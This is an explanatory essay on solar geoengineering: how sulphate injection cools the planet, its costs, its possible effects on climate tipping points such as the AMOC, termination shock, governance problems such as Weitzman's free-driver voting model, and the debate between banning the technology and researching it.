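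In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide at a height of about 20 km into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Rain soon washes such droplets out of the lower air, but in the stratosphere they last for a year or more, and winds carry them around the globe.

Large volcanic eruptions naturally cool the Earth in the way solar geoengineering would. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate that this cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the next year or two, before the temperature recovered. No cut in emissions could act that fast, because most of the carbon dioxide already in the air stays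 there for decades or longer.

The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that sulphate particles cool the planet quickly, but weaker evidence of what a programme lasting decades would do, because the cooling ended before the deep ocean could respond. In a continuous programme, new sulphur would also collect on existing droplets. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner, so doubling the dose would produce less than twice the cooling. Side effects after Pinatubo included a thinner ozone layer and less rain on land. The particles also do not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

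The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 ozone assessment estimated that 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, or about one Pinatubo eruption every year or two. Segall and Margetts think 1 to 2.5 million tonnes a year could offset the recent rise in the planet's energy imbalance, which they expect to cause about 0.75°C of further warming. At the assessment's rate, that much cooling would take 6 to 12 million tonnes a year, about five times their estimate.

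### Who could afford it

Weitzman cites a cost of around $8 billion a year for using solar geoengineering to offset the warming projected for this century. Smith (2020) estimated about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, and Segall and Margetts give a similar figure. India, with an economy of roughly $4 trillion, could pay $18 billion a year with less than half a per cent of its output. These figures cover only the direct cost of delivering the particles, not any damage they might do.

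Besides money, a country would need years to develop and build a fleet, because ordinary aircraft can't carry heavy loads to 20 km. It could start sooner near the poles, where the stratosphere begins lower. Duffey and colleagues (2025) calculated that modified existing jets could release 12 million tonnes a year at 13 km and cool the planet by 0.6°C, though each tonne would cool the planet only about a third as much as one released higher up in the subtropics.

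Other governments would notice such a fleet and could respond with sanctions or force. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. A large power or a group of allies could more plausibly do so than a small state or a billionaire.

Individuals are even less plausible actors. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* describes a scenario in which activists organise online and each launch balloons carrying a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide. At 3 kg per balloon, lifting 8 million tonnes a year would take more than seven million launches a day.

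### Could it prevent tipping?

Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for 15 systems in *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*. They assumed a well-run programme that holds warming at a level such as 1.5°C while the world brings greenhouse gases under control. Such a programme would probably weaken the pressures towards tipping, at least partly, in nine of the systems. For four others, there was too little evidence to tell whether it would help or harm. The evidence was not strong for any of the 15, and reversing a change that had already begun looked much harder than preventing it.

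Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024), in *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, compared the effects of early and late cooling on the AMOC, using a full climate model with very high emissions. One run used particles starting in 2020 to hold warming at 1.5°C. Another let the planet warm until 2080, then rapidly cooled it to the same temperature.

| Start of cooling | AMOC by 2100 | Deep mixing west of Greenland's southern tip | Deep mixing east of it |
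|---|---|---|---|
| Never | About half its initial strength | Stops around 2050 | Stops around 2060 |
| 2020 | Much smaller decline | Stops about a decade later, but returns in some years | Continues |
| 2080 | Stops weakening but does not recover | Does not return | Returns in a single year |

By 2080 the surface water had become too fresh to sink. Cooling makes water denser, but this effect weakens as the water gets colder, so cooling could not make up for the missing salt. The northern Atlantic also became too cold, because the particles cooled it while the weakened AMOC brought it less heat.

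This result comes from one model under extreme emissions, and the runs end only 20 years after the late start. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep solar geoengineering in reserve for an emergency. To protect the AMOC, governments might have to start decades before they knew whether it was in danger, and they can't yet determine that from early-warning signals.

They would also have to choose where to release the particles. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Could Prevent Future Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation Decline* (Bednarz, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which releases in the Northern Hemisphere prevented the AMOC from weakening, while releases in the Southern Hemisphere cooled the planet but made little difference to the AMOC. But cooling mainly the north tends to push the tropical rain belt south. Haywood and colleagues (2013) found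 that three of the four worst droughts in the Sahel between 1900 and 2010 followed large volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere. A programme designed to protect Europe from a colder climate could therefore bring drought to West Africa.

Other systems raise similar conflicts. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, found that high-latitude releases better protected Greenland's ice and northern permafrost, while low-latitude ones better protected the Amazon and coral reefs. The particles could raise or lower the risk to the Antarctic ice sheet, depending on how the releases were designed.

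Estimates of the side effects are still changing as models improve. Earlier work suggested that the particles might weaken the tropical circulation even without changing surface temperatures. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) found no sign of this in more detailed simulations of clouds. This removes one worry about tropical rainfall, but uneven cooling could still cause drought.

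### Glaciers and a dam across the Bering Strait

Engineers could also try to protect a single system. Segall and Margetts favour studying ways to slow the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. Underwater barriers could keep warm seawater away from the ice, or drills could drain the meltwater that helps the glacier slide. They estimate a 40 per cent chance that Thwaites will raise the sea by more than half a metre this century, causing $3 trillion to $10 trillion in direct damage:

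0.4 × $3–10 trillion = $1.2–4 trillion

They compare this with a cost in the tens of billions. But the 40 per cent looks far too high. The whole glacier holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about 65 cm, so more than three-quarters of it would have to be lost by 2100. Scientists at the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration warned in 2024 that the glacier could be lost by the 23rd century. If the chance this century were 4 per cent, the expected damage would be $120 billion to $400 billion, which could still justify a feasibility study costing tens of millions.

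Siegert and colleagues (2025) assessed five proposals for engineering the polar regions, including barriers and drainage, and judged none of them feasible or safe. A barrier's side effects would at least be mostly local, but its builders would still need other states to agree, because the countries that govern Antarctica by treaty decide by consensus.

A dam across the Bering Strait would be riskier. It would stop relatively fresh Pacific water from reaching the Atlantic through the Arctic. Soons and Dijkstra (2025), in *A Constructed Closure of the Bering Strait can Prevent an AMOC Tipping*, found in a simplified climate model that a dam protects the AMOC only if the AMOC has weakened by less than about 6 per cent since pre-industrial times. If it has weakened more, the dam makes a collapse more likely. Some researchers think the AMOC has already lost about 2 Sv, or more than 10 per cent.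 The strait lies between Russia and the United States, so neither could close it alone.

### The free driver

Weitzman pointed out that solar geoengineering reverses the free-rider problem. It is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling, which he called a free driver, can impose its choice on everyone.

Suppose five countries prefer cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0°C. Each can add cooling, and none can remove it. Each country stops when total cooling reaches the amount it prefers, so the fifth continues until the total is 1.0°C, although the median preference is 0.4°C.

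Weitzman proposed that countries vote on each further step of cooling, with a larger majority required the more harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. If too much cooling is three times as harmful, each step would need the support of three-quarters of the countries. In the example, four of the five countries want to go from 0 to 0.2°C of cooling, so that step passes. Only three want to go from 0.2 to 0.4°C, so that step fails. The table shows the total difference between the result and each country's preference, first with too much and too little cooling weighted equally, then with too much cooling given three times the weight.

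| Rule | Cooling | Total harm, errors equal | Total harm, excess counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country must agree | 0°C | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Three-quarters must agree | 0.2°C | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| A simple majority must agree | 0.4°C | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Any country may act | 1.0°C | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Letting any country act is the worst rule in both columns. Doing nothing is almost as good as the best result if excess cooling is especially harmful, but clearly worse than a majority vote if it isn't. The ranking could change if the countries had other preferences. For example, if four of the five countries wanted 1.0°C, a veto by the fifth would be the worst outcome.

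Voting is easier here than in emissions talks because countries don't have to divide up a large bill. But the free driver would have to accept losing the vote, and a government facing a deadly heatwave or a failed monsoon might not. Weitzman describes the model as exploratory, and in it countries disagree only about temperature.

A country that objected might develop a way to warm the planet again, for example by releasing short-lived gases that trap heat. The Grantham Research Institute's *Engineering the planet's temperature* (2019) describes a two-country game by Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz that includes this option. The threat can persuade the free driver to compromise. But if the countries fail to agree, one keeps cooling while the other keeps warming, and both end up worse off. They might also agree to ban all intervention, which could leave them worse off than if the free driver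 had acted unopposed.

Ostrom's case for many independent trials largely fails for solar geoengineering, because no country can test a full-scale programme on its own climate alone. Small outdoor experiments can show how particles form and spread, but measuring the effect on monsoons would require cooling the planet for years, which would amount to deployment.

### If the spraying stops

The particles mask warming without removing its cause. If a programme that was offsetting 1°C of warming stopped suddenly, the particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a couple of years, and most of that warming would return within about a decade. Temperatures would then be rising at around four times the current rate. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

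Such fast warming may be especially dangerous for the AMOC, as the Utrecht simulations suggested. Futerman and colleagues warn that a sudden stop could make tipping more likely than the same amount of warming would at an ordinary pace. They add that the effect of the speed of warming on the AMOC is still uncertain.

The risk also grows with time. If a programme had a 1 per cent chance of failing for good in any year, the chance of failure within a century would be 63 per cent:

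1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A solar geoengineering programme might have to run for a century or longer if countries were slow to cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. If its chance of failure were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that it would fail at some point in a century would be about 10 per cent. The Degrees Initiative's *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a study in which solar geoengineering was worthwhile only with strong emission cuts, an extremely low chance of failure and a slow, well-managed end.

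Parker and Irvine (2018) think many people overestimate the danger of solar geoengineering stopping suddenly. The particles last long enough that another country would have months to resume the injections, and every country would have a strong reason to make sure this happened. Spare aircraft in several countries would make a lasting failure unlikely. This argument is convincing for a broken factory or a change of government, but less so for a world war or a severe pandemic, which could disable all the operators at once. Several operators would also need to agree on a target, or the one that wanted the most cooling would set it.

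Segall and Margetts point to a small example from 2020, when new rules cut the sulphur in ship fuel. Sulphur pollution had been brightening clouds over the oceans, and some warming followed the cut. Most estimates put the warming at only a few hundredths of a degree, so the example confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence of how societies would cope with a large shock.

### Balloons, start-ups and bans

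The American start-up Make Sunsets has already released sulphur dioxide from balloons, and it sells "cooling credits" to pay for the launches. Its first flights took off from Mexico in 2022 without the government's permission, and in January 2023 the environment ministry announced that it would ban such experiments. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's launches in 2025. The amounts were far too small to affect the world's temperature. The company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

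Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own particles and hopes to sell them to governments. The company could not deploy them for long against the wishes of powerful states. But it would profit if a government chose to deploy them, which is a reason for independent scientists to test its safety claims.

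Britain's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate in 2025. The 21 projects include a few small outdoor experiments, and the British government said it had no plans to deploy the technology. In the United States, Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed the conspiracy theory that aircraft already spread secret chemicals. A ban on launches from a state's own territory can't keep out particles released by another country.

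The UN has no binding rules specifically for solar geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint on any climate intervention that might harm biodiversity, with an exception for small experiments. The decision isn't binding, and the United States is not a member of the convention. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, Switzerland proposed an official assessment of the technology, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree. African states wanted an agreement not to use the technology.

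Interest in solar geoengineering has grown faster than the rules governing it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026, where more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders discussed intervening in the climate but remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage. That would make agreement harder, since a country seeking an advantage has less reason to share what it learns.

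### A ban, research or government capacity

Hundreds of academics have signed a call for a non-use agreement, under which governments would stop funding the development of solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and rule out deployment. They argue that no existing institution could control the technology fairly, and that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The record of the climate talks strongly supports the first point. Nearly 200 states have struggled to agree on wording about fossil fuels, so they are unlikely to agree on a target temperature for the planet.

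The evidence for the second point is mixed. Segall and Margetts say surveys often find that learning about solar geoengineering doesn't change people's support for emission cuts, and sometimes find that it increases support. They acknowledge that researchers know less about its effect on governments and companies. An oil exporter could use the prospect of cooling as an excuse to delay emission cuts even if voters did not.

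Supporters of research without deployment reply that a lack of research won't stop a desperate government from trying solar geoengineering. Jesse Reynolds argues in Legal Planet's *We Can't Count on Cutting Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that the world relies too heavily on emission cuts and needs other options, which requires learning more about solar geoengineering. Research can also expose bad plans, as Pflüger and colleagues' simulations did for starting late in an emergency. A workshop sponsored by the Nordic Council of Ministers recommended more research on climate intervention because of the risk to the AMOC, according to SRM360's *SRM & the AMOC* (2026).

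Segall and Margetts want governments to build the capacity to monitor unstable climate systems, develop ways of stabilising them and decide whether to use those methods. They estimate that work on governance and advocacy receives less than $15 million a year, and propose increasing that funding by about $100 million. They want the technologies ready to use within a decade, but do not call for deploying them. They expect the next two or three years to determine whether governments design the rules in advance or improvise them in a crisis.

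Their best argument is that only governments can legitimately deploy the technology or stop someone else from doing so, and few governments have the expertise for either. They estimate that good governance would reduce the expected harm from deployment by 10 to 30 per cent, but they base this on judgement rather than a model. The two capacities they propose can also work against each other, because officials who can detect a secret programme and judge its effects make it harder for any country to act alone, while a fleet that is ready to fly makes it easier.

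A country can build up its capacity to study solar geoengineering without anyone's consent. It can measure particles in the stratosphere, publish its models and fund research in the regions that a change in rainfall would hit hardest. But if it used a fleet of aircraft to spray particles into the stratosphere, it would be choosing a climate for every other country too.
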